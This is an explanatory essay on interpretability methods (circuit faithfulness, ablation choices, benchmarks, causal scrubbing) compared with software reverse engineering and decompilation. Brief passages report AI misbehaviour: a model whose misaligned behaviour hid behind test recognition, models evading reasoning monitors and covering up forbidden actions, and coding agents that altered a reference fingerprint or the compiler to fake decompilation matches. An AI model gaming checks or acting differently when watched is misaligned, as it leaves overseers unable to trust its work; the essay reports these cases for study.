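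The most ambitious hope is to read a network like a program, with a description that holds in every context. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain one obstacle in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Because features share a limited number of dimensions, the weights can imply a strong connection between two features that are never active together in real text. Someone reading the weights as code would mistake this by-product for a working instruction unless they knew which inputs the network receives. So even an account of the whole network seems to need to specify an input distribution.

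Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025, first author Neel Nanda) says that Nanda's team, disappointed by the field's progress, has given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for a safety problem expected later. It recommends trying the simplest methods first.

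The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that try to split a network's activations into separate features. Researchers judged them largely by how accurately the features could rebuild the original activations. The team found it hard to say what a smaller but still nonzero error meant for understanding, and learned more by using the autoencoders on specific tasks. The autoencoders were good at revealing things researchers didn't expect, such as a hidden goal that had been trained into a model, but often did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

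The DeepMind team's leading example of partial understanding being enough is a test of Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior in Anthropic's tests had dropped to zero, apparently because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single contrasting pair of prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with that recognition. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8 percent, and they did not need to know in detail how the model recognizes a test.

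Still, the 8 percent figure depends on a mechanistic claim about what subtracting the direction does to the model. If it also made the model more reckless in general, some of the 8 percent would be a side effect. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty.

In a companion post, Google DeepMind researchers accept that interpretability is "weak at being complete or precise" and choose uses that fit those limits. They would rather gather evidence about why a model did one harmful thing than try to prove that a model is aligned. This is sensible, but it leaves the second problem unsolved. A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding could solve it either. The commenter argued that answering even one question about a network perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere spoils the answer, which requires understanding all the detail.

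*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) criticizes the pragmatists from the opposite direction. It argues that interpretability work requires extra resources, yet pragmatists compare it with methods that never look inside the model. The projects that survive are then those that improved a measurement, whether or not anyone understood more. This is a real risk with poorly chosen tasks. But Google DeepMind allows a proxy task to be a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively, and tasks of that kind do test understanding.

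Events in 2026 have moved the largest teams further toward the pragmatic view. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that Anthropic's team, long the best-known advocate of full explanation, now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how well it can monitor GPT-6 Astra. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to each case. The team is still studying how models think, at several levels of abstraction, so it has mainly changed the level and the use of its claims.

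Some of the most encouraging results for the ambitious side had come out two months earlier. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that he and other researchers had misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

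Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". The percentages also describe only individual neurons. Knowing the main job of nearly every neuron would be a great help in finding algorithms, but it wouldn't explain how the neurons work together to produce an output.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, responds to this work by turning to the distribution of prompts. Researchers took up interpretability partly because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations. Cammarata's company, Goodfire, had also found that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in some models raised their prediction error by only 2.9 percent. That is an average. It could mean a slightly higher error everywhere, or an error almost four times as high on one text in a hundred and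 no change on the rest. For a safety claim, the hundredth text may be the one that matters.

A pragmatist would ask whether the sample claim helps engineers correct surnames faster than, for example, rewording the prompt. Gao would ask what supplies the remaining 0.5 and what the two heads do in other texts. Both are fair questions, and the table shows which one the claim is meant to answer. The pragmatist's question is enough for finding a fault, but a claim that a model has no hidden goal would require answers to Gao's questions about the rest of the network.

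### Two proposals for common rules

Lan and colleagues argue that researchers also need shared rules for checking each other's claims. They point to two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found both partly right, but the two explanations had been impossible to compare because the papers used different methods. Lan and colleagues offer sample checklists for now, and propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines.

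Their sample criteria for a circuit ask for more than the rewritten claim promises:

- The two heads must preserve the behavior when they do the work without the rest of the network, within a tolerance set beforehand. If their 2.5 points survived intact, the right surname would have a probability of 92 percent, compared with 95 for the whole model. That passes a tolerance of five percentage points and fails a tolerance of two.
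- Disturbing the rest of the network must not have a similar effect.
- Neither head can be dispensable.
- The account must still hold when the texts change, for example from news articles to emails.

An auditor would also examine the altered texts used in the experiments. Replacing "Ada Quill" with "Eve Quill" at the first mention should keep the sentence fluent and lower the model's preference for "Quill", because otherwise there is no effect to explain.

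Lan and colleagues also want researchers to test interpretability methods on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) explains why by comparison with a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. Several interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives.

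For the sample claim, suppose silencing the heads removes 2.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across articles. With 100 articles, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.26 to 2.74. The 80 percent condition requires 2.4 points (taking the full margin of 3.0 as exact), which falls inside that interval, so the test is inconclusive. With 900 articles, the interval narrows to between 2.42 and 2.58, and the heads meet the condition.

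Hu and colleagues first warn that every result depends partly on the measurement method, then offer five principles for getting from an observation to a mechanism. They draw on neuroscience, where researchers have faced the same problems for decades.

They ask researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, since the real unit may be one direction within head B's output, or a larger group that includes some neurons. They also distinguish information that is present from information the network uses. A simple classifier might be able to read "preceded by Ada" from the residual stream at "Quill", but if erasing that information doesn't change where head B attends, head B wasn't using it.

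Showing that a component affects behavior doesn't identify its role. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, but permanent damage to it has only temporary effects, because sudden silencing also upsets downstream circuits. Hu and colleagues therefore want predictions that follow from the proposed role. For example, if head B copies the surname whose record matches, then changing the record at "Moss" to "preceded by Ada" and erasing the record at "Quill" should make the model answer "Moss".

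The parts must also fit together as claimed. Suppose head A directly supplies only 0.1 of the 2.5 points and head B the other 2.4. Silencing A alone should remove about 0.1 points if the heads work independently, but nearly all 2.5 if B relies on A's record. Hu and colleagues' last principle concerns what stays the same under other conditions, such as in a copy of the model trained from a different random start. If other heads do the copying there, it may be better to make claims about the algorithm than about particular heads.

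Lan and colleagues' ten steps for auditing an experiment and Hu and colleagues' principles would both make the sample claim considerably harder to get wrong. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor, and Hu and colleagues don't expect one study to apply every principle. But neither proposal includes a step for stating the intended use. An engineer and the hospital could follow every step and principle, get the same results, and still need different answers about whether two heads are enough.

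## Testing whether the named parts produce the behavior

Suppose the engineer has written out the full claim about heads A and B. Observing the two heads can't settle whether it is true, because head B may give most of its attention to "Quill" while another part of the model supplies the answer. To find out what produces the behavior, the engineer has to change something inside the network and run it again.

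### Patching a program and patching a network

Software analysts also run such tests, for example on the four instructions that flag bank accounts holding less than 100. An analyst can overwrite the fourth instruction, which stores the 1, with one that does nothing. If the program then stops flagging accounts, the fourth instruction was necessary. She can also copy all four into an otherwise empty program and feed it balances. If it flags the right ones, the four are sufficient. Or she can pause the program just after the first instruction, change the loaded balance from 500 to 50, and see whether the program flags an account it would otherwise not flag.

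Interpretability researchers use three tests to check whether the named parts produce the behavior. They ablate a component, which means replacing its activity with a neutral or unrelated value, to see whether the behavior disappears. They ablate everything except the proposed circuit to see whether the behavior survives. In activation patching, they copy a component's activation from the run on one input into the run on another to see how the behavior changes.

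The comparison breaks down over what counts as removing something. A processor has an instruction for doing nothing, so an analyst can take out one instruction and leave the rest as they were. A network has no equivalent. Later layers use whatever number arrives from head B, and training has fitted them to the numbers it usually produces. Even zero is an arbitrary choice, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes, since there is no reason to expect a component's neutral state to be zero. The researcher has to pick a replacement, and the usual ones remove different things:

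| Method | Replacement | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Nothing the component produced, even the part that never changes |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over a set of texts | Whatever those texts have in common |
| Resample ablation (a form of activation patching) | The component's activation on another text | Whatever the two texts have in common |

Niels and Iván, who examined circuit metrics during a research training program, describe a case in which the choice between zero and resample ablation determines whether a circuit passes. In their example, a component outside the circuit outputs the same nonzero value on every text in the task, and later layers rely on that value. The circuit fails under zero ablation, which removes the value, but passes under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical one.

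### A score for sufficiency

Suppose someone proposes that 20 heads complete repeated names in a different model. The sufficiency test goes like this:

1. Choose a metric, here the score of the right surname minus the score of the other surname in the text.
2. Run the whole network on the test articles. The average is 4.0.
3. Replace the activity of every component and run it again. The average is 0.5, which serves as the baseline.
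4. Restore the 20 heads, leave everything else replaced, and run it a third time. The average is 3.5.
5. Work out how much of the distance from the baseline to the whole network the circuit covers.

faithfulness = (circuit − ablated) / (full − ablated) = (3.5 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.86

A score of 1 means the circuit alone favors the right surname as strongly as the whole network does. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) both use this formula.

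A second researcher tests the same 20 heads with another ablation method. The whole network still scores 4.0, because that run involves no ablation, but the circuit now scores 2.0 and the baseline 1.5. Faithfulness is (2.0 − 1.5) / (4.0 − 1.5), or 0.20, so this researcher would report a failure where the first would report a near-complete success. Leaving out the baseline would inflate the second result to 2.0 / 4.0, or 50 percent, even though 1.5 of the 2.0 points are there without the circuit.

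To test necessity, the researcher ablates the 20 heads and leaves the rest of the network running. If the heads are necessary, the same formula should then give a result near 0. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. If two separate groups of heads can each complete the name, each group is sufficient but neither is necessary. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behavior. They also warn that such ratios can go far above 1 or below 0, especially when the denominator is small.

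The difference between two words' scores can also miss changes in the probabilities. Suppose the whole network gives "Quill" a probability of 80 percent, "Moss" 4 percent and all other words 16 percent, while the circuit alone gives them 40, 2 and 58 percent. Both favor "Quill" over "Moss" by 20 to 1, so the difference in scores is the same and the circuit looks perfect. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) compares all the probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Here it is about 0.38 (counting the other words as one outcome). If cutting every connection in the network gives a divergence of 1.5, Khadka's faithfulness score is 1 − 0.38/1.5, or 0.75.

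### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and found the circuit that Gao later used for comparison. They gave the model unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the other one 99.3 percent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 points in favor of the right name.

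That success rate comes from comparing only the two names. The model gave the right name an average probability of 49 percent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scored the model's actual next word and found that word right on about 80 percent of the sentences it tested.

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds all the names in the sentence, discards any that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. To find the heads responsible, they worked backward from the prediction. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John and on a matching one with three unrelated names, then copied one head's output from the second run into the first, but only along the paths that led directly to the prediction. A large drop in the score difference meant that the head mattered. They then looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on. This produced 26 heads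 of seven kinds:

| Kind of head | Proposed job |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record, just after the first "John", that "John" came before |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and record where it was |
| Induction heads | Do the same by another route, using the previous token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Carry this to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
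| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The sufficiency test kept these heads at the positions where they were supposed to act and replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Those sentences share the grammar of the originals, so the averages preserve the information that a name should come next, but not which one. The average score difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance.

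In the necessity test, Wang and colleagues silenced all the name movers at once, but the score difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over the copying. That is how they discovered these heads, the backup name movers. They also proposed tests for missing and unnecessary parts, and the circuit failed the hardest of these.

Wang and colleagues measured the 87 percent with the MLPs left running throughout. The model can't do the task at all when every MLP after the first layer is silenced, so the 26 heads are sufficient only in combination with the MLPs.

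### How far the score depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, looked at seven published studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. The studies differed in whether they ablated whole components or single connections, what they replaced them with, at which positions in the text, and whether they broke a working run or repaired a broken one. Miller and colleagues then varied the method on the indirect-object circuit and got faithfulness scores above 100 percent and below 0.

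Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections acting at particular positions. Under the test that best fits this description, the median score was well over 100 percent, which means the circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Scores were lower when the test used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, or ablated at every position in the sentence instead of at particular ones.

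Even the order of the arithmetic changed the score. Suppose the model's margin is 4.0 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's margins are 3.2 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 90 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 80 and 500, which average 290. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which also gives the lower scores on their data. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many of the sentences.

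The circuit also did better on sentences that mention the answer second ("When John and Mary…") than on those that mention it first. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for all four circuits that an automated method found in GPT-2, including the one it found using only sentences that mention the answer first. These circuits were poor (none scored above 0.20 on either word order), but the shared pattern suggests that the two word orders are partly different tasks.

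Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the circuit's task. Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its true circuit was known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. Earlier researchers had tested three automated methods that used resample ablation, but they graded the results against the correct circuit for zero ablation, so all three methods seemed to make mistakes. All three were perfect when graded against the correct circuit for resample ablation.

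For GPT-2, a researcher can reasonably use either method: zero ablation suits a claim that includes how the model predicts that a name should come next, while mean ablation suits a claim about which name it predicts, given that a name comes next. But the 87 percent figure is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the method.

A circuit's score can still depend on the ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates a behavior in a smaller circuit, and it relies on resample ablation throughout. When its circuits for completing Python function documentation were tested with mean ablation instead, those in two models scored 0.00, while one in a third still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that scores become more sensitive to the method as researchers ablate more of the network. This is a concern because researchers most want small circuits,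 which leave more of the network to ablate.

A sufficiency test alone can also favor the wrong heads. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) adapts language models to languages with little training data. In one Llama model, a comparison group of heads labeled "near-zero" had the best zero-ablation faithfulness on several languages, yet silencing that group did much less damage than silencing the proposed circuit. The paper's explanation is that other heads can perform the same function, or that zeroing everything else removes heads that interfered.

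One sensible approach is to report how an effect varies with the test method. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) fixes a set of heads, tests them by removing them and by patching in two directions, and reports how the effect changes, without assuming that one circuit is correct under every method.

### Benchmarks and random circuits

Another response is to make everyone use the same testing method. MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, pairs each test text with a fixed altered version and takes all replacement activations from that version. It covers the indirect-object task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colors, and school science questions, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each circuit-finding method must supply circuits of increasing size, starting at 0.1 percent of the network's connections. The benchmark then plots faithfulness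 against size and measures the area between that curve and a perfect score of 1, so 0 is the best result.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, choosing connections at random scores 0.75. A method would get the same score if its circuits did nothing until they contained three quarters of the network and then worked perfectly. The best methods score 0.02. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that several new methods matched that score in a competition on the benchmark. On the harder science questions in Llama-3.1, the best score was 0.18, against 0.74 for random choice. Success didn't always carry over between models. One entry scored 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5.

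The benchmark has a separate score, the average faithfulness across circuit sizes, for circuits that are meant to perform well. One entry scored 2.43 in GPT-2. On average, its circuits favored the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model does, presumably because they left out parts of the model that work against that name. Such circuits may be useful to someone who wants better performance, but they describe the model's behavior poorly.

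MIB also includes a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. Researchers can therefore check a method directly by measuring the probability that it ranks a connection inside that circuit above one outside it. Guessing should give about 0.5.

| Method of ranking connections | Distance from GPT-2 on the indirect-object task (0 is best) | Recovery of the known circuit (1 is best) |
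|---|---|---|
| Patch each connection separately, using paired texts | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Fast approximation, using paired texts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Fast approximation, using averages | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The method with the best faithfulness in the table was the worst at finding the true circuit, and an approximation that did poorly on faithfulness was the best at finding it. These results don't clearly contradict each other, because the two columns concern different models and Mueller and colleagues ran the first method, which is slow, on fewer examples. But part of the advantage in the faithfulness column comes from the benchmark itself, which uses paired texts and so, as Mueller and colleagues point out, favors methods that also use them.

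Many researchers now also compare each circuit with random sets of connections of the same size, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* develops formal statistical tests. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits ranked above all 100 of their random counterparts. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for circuits that distinguish living from nonliving things, found that circuits in four models beat random sets by 86 to 94 percentage points in faithfulness. *Circuit Condensation* uses the comparison to test whether a circuit is necessary. Cutting an indirect-object circuit typically reduced accuracy to 0.52, while cutting as many random connections left it at 0.98.

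Khadka trained an AI agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small. The agent's circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had 628 connections and a faithfulness of 0.997. A random set of 628 connections scored 0.00, and so did the rest of the network with the circuit removed. Khadka also checked the circuit against earlier work and found that it contained all seven components people had identified by hand.

A random set of connections is a weak baseline, though. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 connections between components. If someone draws 628 of them at random, the probability that the set includes all of any given chain of three is about 8 in a million, so most of the drawn connections don't lead to the output. Outperforming a random set shows that a circuit's particular connections matter, but another sensible circuit might do just as well. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit without the backup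 and negative name movers. Its margin was within 0.1 points of the full model's, closer than that of their own 26 heads, although they could easily show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Khadka also used a stronger baseline, the same number of connections with the highest scores from a standard ranking method, and the agent's circuits matched or outperformed it on nine of ten behaviors.

### From location to algorithm

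None of these scores depends on the explanation of the circuit. The formula uses a list of components to keep and three averages. If Wang and colleagues had misdescribed what every head in their table does, the circuit would still have scored 87 percent. Similarly, an analyst can overwrite the jump after Photoshop's serial-number check so that the program accepts any number. She has then shown where the check is, but she still can't write a valid serial number.

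Wang and colleagues therefore tested the heads' functions separately. To check that the name movers copy, they calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They also tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the repeated name or its position. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from sentences with altered position signals had at least 88 percent of the effect of disrupting the S-inhibition heads directly. Using sentences with other names in the same positions had less than 8 percent of that effect. So this part of the circuit passes on mostly positions, which the faithfulness score could not have revealed. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce the position signal.

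Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turns such checks into a general procedure. It argues that researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task. They rarely mean that later layers ignore the component, since replacing its output with huge numbers would wreck almost any model. Resampling tests the claim directly by replacing the output with a normal one from an unrelated input. Redwood argues that zero and mean ablation test a slightly different network.

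Here is a simplified version of Redwood's own example. A small network reads three numbers from 0 to 7 and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their answers, and part C doesn't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), the procedure works backward from the output:

- The hypothesis says that D needs only a yes or no from A. So the procedure picks another input whose first number is greater than 3, perhaps (4, 0, 2), and uses A's activation from that.
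- It does the same for B, perhaps with (1, 7, 3).
- It takes C's activation from any input at all.
- It applies the same rule to whatever feeds A and B, so A also receives unrelated second and third numbers.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer yes. The procedure repeats this for many inputs and compares the network's average performance with that of the original network.

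Ordinary ablation would have replaced only C. Causal scrubbing also replaces the activations of the important parts with activations that should be equivalent under the hypothesis. If A passed on the size of the first number and D used it, the swap from 5 to 4 could change the result, and the hypothesis would fail even though A's place in it was correct. To test the sample claim, causal scrubbing would replace head A's record at "Quill" with one from another article, where "Ada" comes before a different surname. If the claim is correct, the model should still predict "Quill".

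Few circuits would easily pass causal scrubbing. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao's team studied models with few connections and found one part of causal scrubbing much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They used mean ablation, and also confirmed that removing the circuit destroyed the behavior. They argue that unnatural activations should hurt a circuit much more often than they help it, so a high score is unlikely to be an accident. That is plausible for most circuits, though Miller and colleagues got some scores above 100 percent with mean ablation.

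Redwood says that even causal scrubbing can't eliminate every wrong hypothesis, because it tests only which inputs a part treats as equivalent. For numbers from 0 to 7, the third binary digit from the right is 1 exactly when the number is greater than 3. One researcher might say that part A compares the first number with 3, and another that it reads this digit. Both hypotheses allow the same replacements, so they get the same score on every run. They would differ for 8, which is greater than 3 but is 1000 in binary, with a 0 as the third digit from the right, but the test never includes an 8.

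## Testing what the account leaves out

An account of a program or network can leave out untested inputs like the 8, some of the code or weights, or some of the parts that contribute to a behavior. People may call an account "complete" when it avoids just one of these omissions.

For example, an analyst might read all four instructions that a bank's program uses to flag accounts with balances below 100. She has then covered all of that code and every possible balance. But if another function flags accounts with overdue loans, she still can't fully explain why the program flags accounts.

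### How much of a program runs

Analysts who run malware in a sandbox see only the code that executes. In *Does Every Second Count?* (2021), Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues measured how much code that is. They ran 100,000 Windows programs, 86,000 of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each and recorded every basic block that executed. A basic block is a stretch of instructions with no jumps into or out of the middle. They set aside about a tenth of the programs for showing too little activity, which could happen when a program detected the sandbox or lacked a file it needed.

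The first two minutes revealed 98 percent of the blocks that ran at any time during the test. That percentage overstates how much of each program two minutes can reveal, because it leaves out code that never ran. To estimate the total, Küchler and colleagues copied each program's memory just before it ended and disassembled the code they found there. Measured against that total, coverage was only about 22 percent overall, and generally between 10 and 40 percent.

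At those rates, a program with 10,000 blocks would run about 2,160 of them in 15 minutes. About 2,117 would appear in the first two minutes and 43 in the other thirteen. The remaining 7,840 would never run. Some of them might only handle errors, but the analyst can't learn that from the run. (The total is itself an estimate, because disassemblers can mistake data for code.)

Running the programs for longer revealed little new code. They kept making requests to the operating system at a steady rate, but mostly from code that had already run, much as ransomware uses the same instructions to encrypt each file. To see new code, an analyst usually has to change the conditions. For example, Blackmoon, a family of banking malware, looks for particular programs to inject its code into, and it quit because none of them was running in the sandbox.

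Another *SoK* survey of malware research, by Omar Alrawi and colleagues, shows how much the conditions can matter. They ran 1,471 malware samples in two sandboxes and set up one according to guidelines drawn from earlier studies. The guidelines include making the machine look used, with documents, pictures and browser activity. The sandbox that followed them recorded 1.6 to 11.3 times as much activity as the other.

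### Correct on the inputs someone tried

A program may still go wrong on untested inputs even if every line of it has run. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, looked for such errors in C code that decompilers, most of them language models, had reconstructed from binaries. Researchers usually check a reconstruction with a few tests supplied with the benchmark. Liu and colleagues also ran the reconstructions on inputs from a fuzzer, a tool that keeps varying a program's inputs to reach more of its code. Of the reconstructions that had passed every supplied test, 4.9 percent behaved differently from the original on at least one new input.

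One of the functions numbers the cells of a grid and converts a cell's number into coordinates. It divides the grid into vertical bands six cells wide, though the last may have a different width. None of the ten supplied tests reaches the last band. One model's reconstruction passed all ten but gave the right answer on only 70 of 100 new inputs.

In a grid 16 cells wide and 8 high, the first two bands hold 6 × 8 × 2 = 96 cells, so cell 100 is in the last band, which is only four cells wide. The original function returns the coordinates (12, 6) for this cell. The reconstruction uses a single variable for both the normal width and the width of the last band, so it treats all the bands as four cells wide and returns (8, −2), which is outside the grid.

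The uglier code from the traditional decompilers Ghidra and Hex-Rays was right on all 100 inputs. Liu and colleagues point out that even their own test can only find disagreements, so a reconstruction that passes may still fail on some other input.

### Matching every instruction

Matching decompilation doesn't require test inputs. The analyst writes source code, compiles it, and compares the result with the original binary. If all the instructions and data match, the two programs behave the same way on every input.

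Time Extension (2026) reported in August that fans had reached a 100 percent match for the source code of *GoldenEye 007*, a 1997 Nintendo 64 game, after more than nine years of work by dozens of people.

In *Decomperson*, Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) proposed using the match to measure how well someone understands a program. One of their slides reads "Perfect understanding = perfect decompilation". They argue that source code is more precise than a description in words. For example, "This function averages a list of integers" doesn't specify what happens when the list is empty, whereas source code does.

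A 24-hour contest tested the idea with 23 programs in five programming languages. Contestants saw their own compiled instructions beside the target's, with the differences highlighted. The comparison tool replaced memory addresses with labels, because a correct function can end up at a different address. Of the 188 people who submitted code, 91 matched at least one program perfectly.

But someone can understand a program without matching it. In one contest, nobody matched a program that draws a fractal, although the top two teams passed all its behavioral tests and reproduced at least 90 percent of its instructions. The winners had set up one small data structure slightly differently, which changed how the compiler assigned the processor's registers. In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, Lewis describes an 86-instruction function in the game *Snowboard Kids 2*. He knew it computed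 an inverse square root, but neither he nor Anthropic's Claude had matched it after months of trying.

It is also possible to match a program without understanding it. The analyst of the bank's program could write this line:

`if (*(int *)(p + 8) < 100) *(int *)(p + 12) = 1;`

Reconstructed source code can compile to the same four instructions as the bank's original source, so the match would be perfect. But someone could write it by translating those instructions one at a time, without knowing that the program has anything to do with money.

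Real projects contain a lot of code like this. Lewis's project to decompile *Snowboard Kids 2* reached a full match after just under two years of work with AI coding agents, but Lewis wrote in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that this "doesn't mean the source is perfectly understood". Many functions still had tool-generated names, and many data structures needed cleaning up. When the *Majora's Mask* decompilation reached 100 percent, its leader likewise said there was "plenty of documentation left" (Nintendo Life, 2024). Lewis's project found a previously unknown cheat code while documenting the cheat system, when somebody had to work out what the code was for.

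A match doesn't identify the original source code either. *Echo* (Bi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes source code, compiles it, and uses the differences from the target to correct its next attempt. The system exactly matched 22 of 62 functions in the Mirai malware. It did this without the original compiler settings, by finding other combinations of source code and settings that produced the same instructions.

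AI agents have also found ways to produce a match without doing the work. When Claude couldn't match one function in *Snowboard Kids 2*, it changed the stored fingerprint of the original game that the project used to check the result. Lewis had to undo everything that came after. gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes an agent that modified the compiler to get matches for a 2001 Game Boy Advance game. Both projects still benefited from their agents, but a match is evidence only if the agent can't alter the compiler or the reference.

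The Game Boy project also shows how long a behavior can stay hidden when nobody tries the input that triggers it. Claude found a minigame that apparently no player had discovered in 25 years. To reach it, the player holds five buttons while the game starts, which opens a screen for deleting saved games, and then presses Select while holding Up.

### The instruction that did nothing

In 2019, the hacking group hxp set a puzzle called "md15" that defeated an apparently careful analysis. Contestants received a program that asks for 16 characters, combines them separately with the letters "h", "x" and "p", and applies a hash function to each result. It accepts the input only if all three hashes match stored values. The hash function looked like MD5, which scrambles its input in 64 operations. There is no known practical way to recover an unknown input from its MD5 hash, so the puzzle seemed impossible.

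oranav, in *MD15 writeup*, describes how one team solved it. They first suspected a bug in the program's MD5 code, which came from a little-known public library. They compiled a test program from the library and compared it with a standard version of MD5 on a billion random inputs. All the results agreed. They also ran the puzzle program itself in a debugger, and its hashes were what MD5 should give.

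The team got no further until hxp reminded contestants that this was a reverse engineering puzzle. They decided to account for every byte in the file. One of them then noticed a strange no-op, an instruction that does nothing. Compilers often insert no-ops as padding, and the team's disassembler had labeled this one as padding.

This no-op was seven bytes long. Instructions on this type of processor vary in length, so the same bytes can encode a different instruction if the processor starts reading at a different point. Read from the fourth byte, they formed a jump to another part of the program. hxp had altered the start-up code, which runs before the main program, so that the processor would start reading at that fourth byte.

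The jump led to code just past the program's stated end. The operating system loads programs in blocks of 4,096 bytes, so it loaded the extra code along with the rest of the last block. The team's tools stopped at the stated end, so they didn't show this code. If the input met certain conditions, the hidden code rewrote the hash function in memory so that only the first 12 operations counted. The team reversed those 12 with ordinary equations and got the answer.

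hxp's own solution, which Rschju, in *MD5 Preimages from Multiple Outputs with Known Input Differentials*, presents as a mock academic paper, explains why the trick works. Compilers add much the same start-up code to most programs, so analysts tend to skip it. Several common tools also leave out anything beyond the stated end, even when the user asks one of them to disassemble everything.

The billion tests couldn't have revealed any of this, because they ran on the library, not the puzzle program. Running them on the puzzle program might not have helped either. With 95 printable characters, there are 95^16, or about 4 × 10^31, possible inputs. A billion random tests without a mismatch would show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 3 inputs in a billion behave differently, which still allows about 10^23 exceptions. The program may have computed MD5 for nearly every input, but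 it didn't for the one the team needed.

### Comparing a circuit and a network after the same damage

Matching a neural network's outputs is not enough to show understanding, because a copy of its weights gives the same output on every input. Measuring how many of the weights a test uses, as code coverage does for lines of code, doesn't help either, because a single run uses nearly all of them. Researchers who study circuits therefore mostly ask whether a circuit includes everything that contributes to the behavior.

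The faithfulness score can't answer this, because it compares the circuit with the intact network. Wang and colleagues, who found the indirect-object circuit, proposed removing the same parts from both and comparing them again. If K is any subset of the circuit's parts, then

incompleteness = | score of the circuit without K − score of the network without K |

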